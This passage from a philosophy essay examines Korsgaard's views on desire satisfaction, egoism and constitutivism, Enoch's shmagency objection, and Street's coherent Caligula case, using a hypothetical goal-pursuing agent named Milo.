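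The numbers also have to measure something, perhaps the pleasure of knowing that one has got what one wanted. Korsgaard retells a story that John Rawls used in his classes, about a man leaving for a war in which he may die. The devil offers him a choice. Either his family will flourish while he hears that they are miserable, or they will be miserable while he hears that they are flourishing. He will forget having chosen. Since he loves his family, he should obviously choose the first, but if he is after the pleasure of believing that his wishes have come true, he should choose the second. Korsgaard concludes that what matters is getting what one wants, whether or not one ever finds out.

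Desires then need weights, because nobody thinks it rational to satisfy the largest number of them regardless of their importance. Perhaps each weight should reflect how good a reason there is to satisfy the desire. But some reasons might take absolute priority over others, so adding up the weights could give the wrong answer. Adding makes more sense if the weights reflect only how badly Milo wants each thing, but it then expresses a particular theory of what is good for a person, which Korsgaard traces to the British empiricists. She concludes that maximizing satisfaction is a substantive view of the good. An egoist can insist that the maximum is the good, and she admits that no argument can change his mind, but she says this is true of anyone who holds a dogma.

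Decision theorists have a good reply to part of this. In modern decision theory, a utility function usually summarizes a person's preferences between whole outcomes rather than measuring the strength of separate desires. If Milo prefers a day with the pike to a day with the honey and the mended roof, then any utility function that represents his preferences gives the fishing day a higher number, and he maximizes utility by fishing. The theory requires only that his preferences be consistent (they can't run in a circle, for example), not that he add 3 and 4.

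This means decision theory doesn't require Milo to give up the pike, but it doesn't solve his problem. He had three desires and no ranking of the possible days, and the theory needs a ranking to start from. Korsgaard complains that the word "preference" hides this. If a preference is a judgement about what deserves to come first, it already contains a standard for ends. If it is a psychological fact, perhaps about which desire is stronger, she thinks people should say so. Decision theorists could accept that it is a psychological fact. Milo might be disposed to pick the fishing day over the other one, and to be consistent in all his other choices. He would then have orderly preferences without any opinion about what is worth preferring.

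Korsgaard also thinks reason may require people to balance their projects by considering how pursuing one affects the others. Even efficiency depends on this, because the time Milo saves on the rope matters only if he has some other use for it. She suggests, though she admits the idea is vague, that someone who never balanced his projects would be "a mere heap of projects", each taking him over completely while it lasted. Milo can avoid this. If he looks at the clouds before leaving for the river, he is taking the roof into account, and he can do so without asking whether staying dry is worthwhile.

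Milo can't be an egoist in Korsgaard's sense, though. If Joan goes to the dentist only because her desire to avoid a toothache is stronger than her fear of the drill, no egoistic principle has moved her. For the principle to move her, the thought that going is better for her overall must be able to get her there when her other desires would not. Korsgaard points out that egoism therefore needs the same power that Kant needed for morality, which is the power to be moved by a thought that reason itself supplies. She says that only "completely wanton action" is compatible with the view that nothing but desire can prompt people to act. Milo's life may be orderly and even prosperous, but he isn't pursuing his own good as such.

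### Agents and shmagents

Constitutivism might imply that Milo is subject to further norms just because he acts. It is the view that some norms bind agents because following them, or being committed to them, is part of being an agent. Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, explains its appeal with the example of someone building a ladder. The ladder should have rungs because otherwise nobody could climb it. If the builder asks why anyone should be able to climb it, the only answer is that this is what ladders are for. Perhaps questions about why we should act in certain ways also end with an answer about what action is for. Korsgaard thinks action is for constituting oneself as an agent.

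The philosopher David Enoch replied by inventing the "shmagent", a being who is very like an agent but lacks the feature supposedly essential to agency. When a constitutivist tells him that he can't be an agent without aiming to constitute himself, the shmagent says he is happy not to be one. *New Shmagency Worries* explains the objection by comparing agency to chess, whose rules don't give anyone a reason to play it instead of a similar game, "shmess". The norms of agency likewise don't seem to matter unless there is a reason to be an agent.

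If agency requires people to endorse their ends, Milo is something like a shmagent. But he would never ask Enoch's question, why he should be an agent, because that question asks for a reason, and Milo doesn't ask for reasons to have his ends. Constitutivists argue against Enoch that, because the question asks for a reason, nobody can raise it without already being an agent. Some add that the norms of agency have authority because nobody can escape being an agent. Enoch answers that inescapability isn't enough, since a person might be unable to leave a game and still play it half-heartedly, without accepting its aims. That seems right, because being unable to leave an activity doesn't by itself give someone a reason to take part in it.

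Milo's case suggests another problem with inescapability. If an agent is anything that pursues goals by taking means, then agency is very hard to escape, and Milo is an agent. But the norms Korsgaard cares about most are supposed to come from a richer kind of agency, which involves standing back from one's desires and asking whether to act on them. Milo avoids this richer kind effortlessly. A constitutivist therefore can't show that only the simpler kind is inescapable and then derive norms from the richer one.

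Constitutivists may not need inescapability. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there were no reason to be an agent. This is a good reply to Enoch, since tenants have reasons to pay the rent even if they had no reason to become tenants. It would let Korsgaard say that reflective people like Joan are subject to norms that don't apply to Milo. But it doesn't explain how the nature of agency produces reasons for Joan. According to *The Shmagency Question* (2015), philosophers on both sides have overestimated Enoch's objection because they have misunderstood where agency's norm gets its authority.

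Silverstein has a different objection to Korsgaard's version, which would apply even if everyone were an agent of the rich kind. On Korsgaard's account, the standard for being an action is also the standard for being a good one. Aristotle thought that an eye that can't see is an eye in name only. By the same reasoning, behaviour that fails to constitute its agent wouldn't be action at all, so it couldn't be bad action. Korsgaard answers that action comes in degrees, so behaviour can be defective and still be action to some extent. Silverstein replies that the worse someone's behaviour is, the less of an action it is and the less the standard for actions applies to it, so the charge of irrationality would be weakest against the people who most deserved it.

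Korsgaard's comparison with English grammar suggests a better answer. In a note to her lecture, she says that a speaker who breaks a grammatical rule is still subject to it because the speaker is recognizably trying to speak English. Silverstein considers a similar answer, distinguishing what a house does from what it is *for*, since a house can be for giving shelter and still leak.

This answer works well for the instrumental principle. Milo is trying to get honey, and trying to get something involves taking means to it, so he fails to meet a standard when he neglects the rope. But he isn't trying to act on principles he could endorse, at least not in any sense he would recognize, so we can't criticize him for doing that badly, just as we can't criticize a man speaking French for breaking the rules of English.

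### Street's Caligula

Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that reasons come from the agent's own point of view, but denies that being an agent commits anyone to particular values. On Street's view, Humean constructivism, a person has reason to do whatever follows from what she already values. The instrumental principle comes with valuing, because someone who thinks she has conclusive reason to pursue an end must also think she has reason to take the means she knows are necessary.

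Street's hardest case, taken from Allan Gibbard, is an ideally coherent Caligula who aims only to make other people suffer as much as possible. He has no false beliefs about how to do this, and none of his values conflict. Street accepts that this Caligula has reason to torture people, though everyone else may have excellent reason to stop him.

Korsgaard thinks that if Caligula values anything, he is committed to valuing humanity. Street asks what kind of claim this is. It could mean that every agent has a reason to value humanity, regardless of what the agent thinks, but this is the realism that both Street and Korsgaard reject. Or it could mean that nobody counts as an agent without valuing humanity. In that case, if Caligula doesn't value humanity, he isn't an agent, but not being an agent gives him no reason to start valuing it.

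One Kantian reply uses the instrumental principle against Street. Some things are necessary for pursuing any end. Caligula has to be alive to torture anyone, and even someone who wants to kill himself has to be alive to do it. If people have reason to take the necessary means to their ends, then everyone with any end has reason to secure these universal means. Street must then either accept that some reasons bind every agent, which sounds Kantian, or reject the instrumental principle. Rejecting it would probably mean giving up on reasons altogether, since Street's own theory depends on it.

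But Street can accept reasons of this kind while accepting little of Kant's view, since they include a reason to stay alive just long enough to kill oneself, which is not what Kant had in mind. A defender of the reply might add that people also need some freedom to pursue their ends. Caligula can agree that this is true of both him and his victims, but he doesn't care about their ends, so the instrumental principle gives him reason to keep them alive only while he has a use for them. Getting from what he needs to what he owes other people takes a further argument, and Street is sceptical that any argument from agency can establish moral values.

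Caligula is a counterexample to the view that coherent agents must have good ends, but he isn't a being that only pursues goals. He values making people suffer and treats their suffering as a reason to act. Street thinks that a being who took nothing to be a reason would not be an agent. Suppose Milo's desires changed and he began hurting people as efficiently as Caligula does, still with no view about whether it was worth doing. On Street's theory, only Caligula would have reasons to go on. Street therefore agrees with Korsgaard that having reasons depends on valuing something, but not that a principle must determine what to value.
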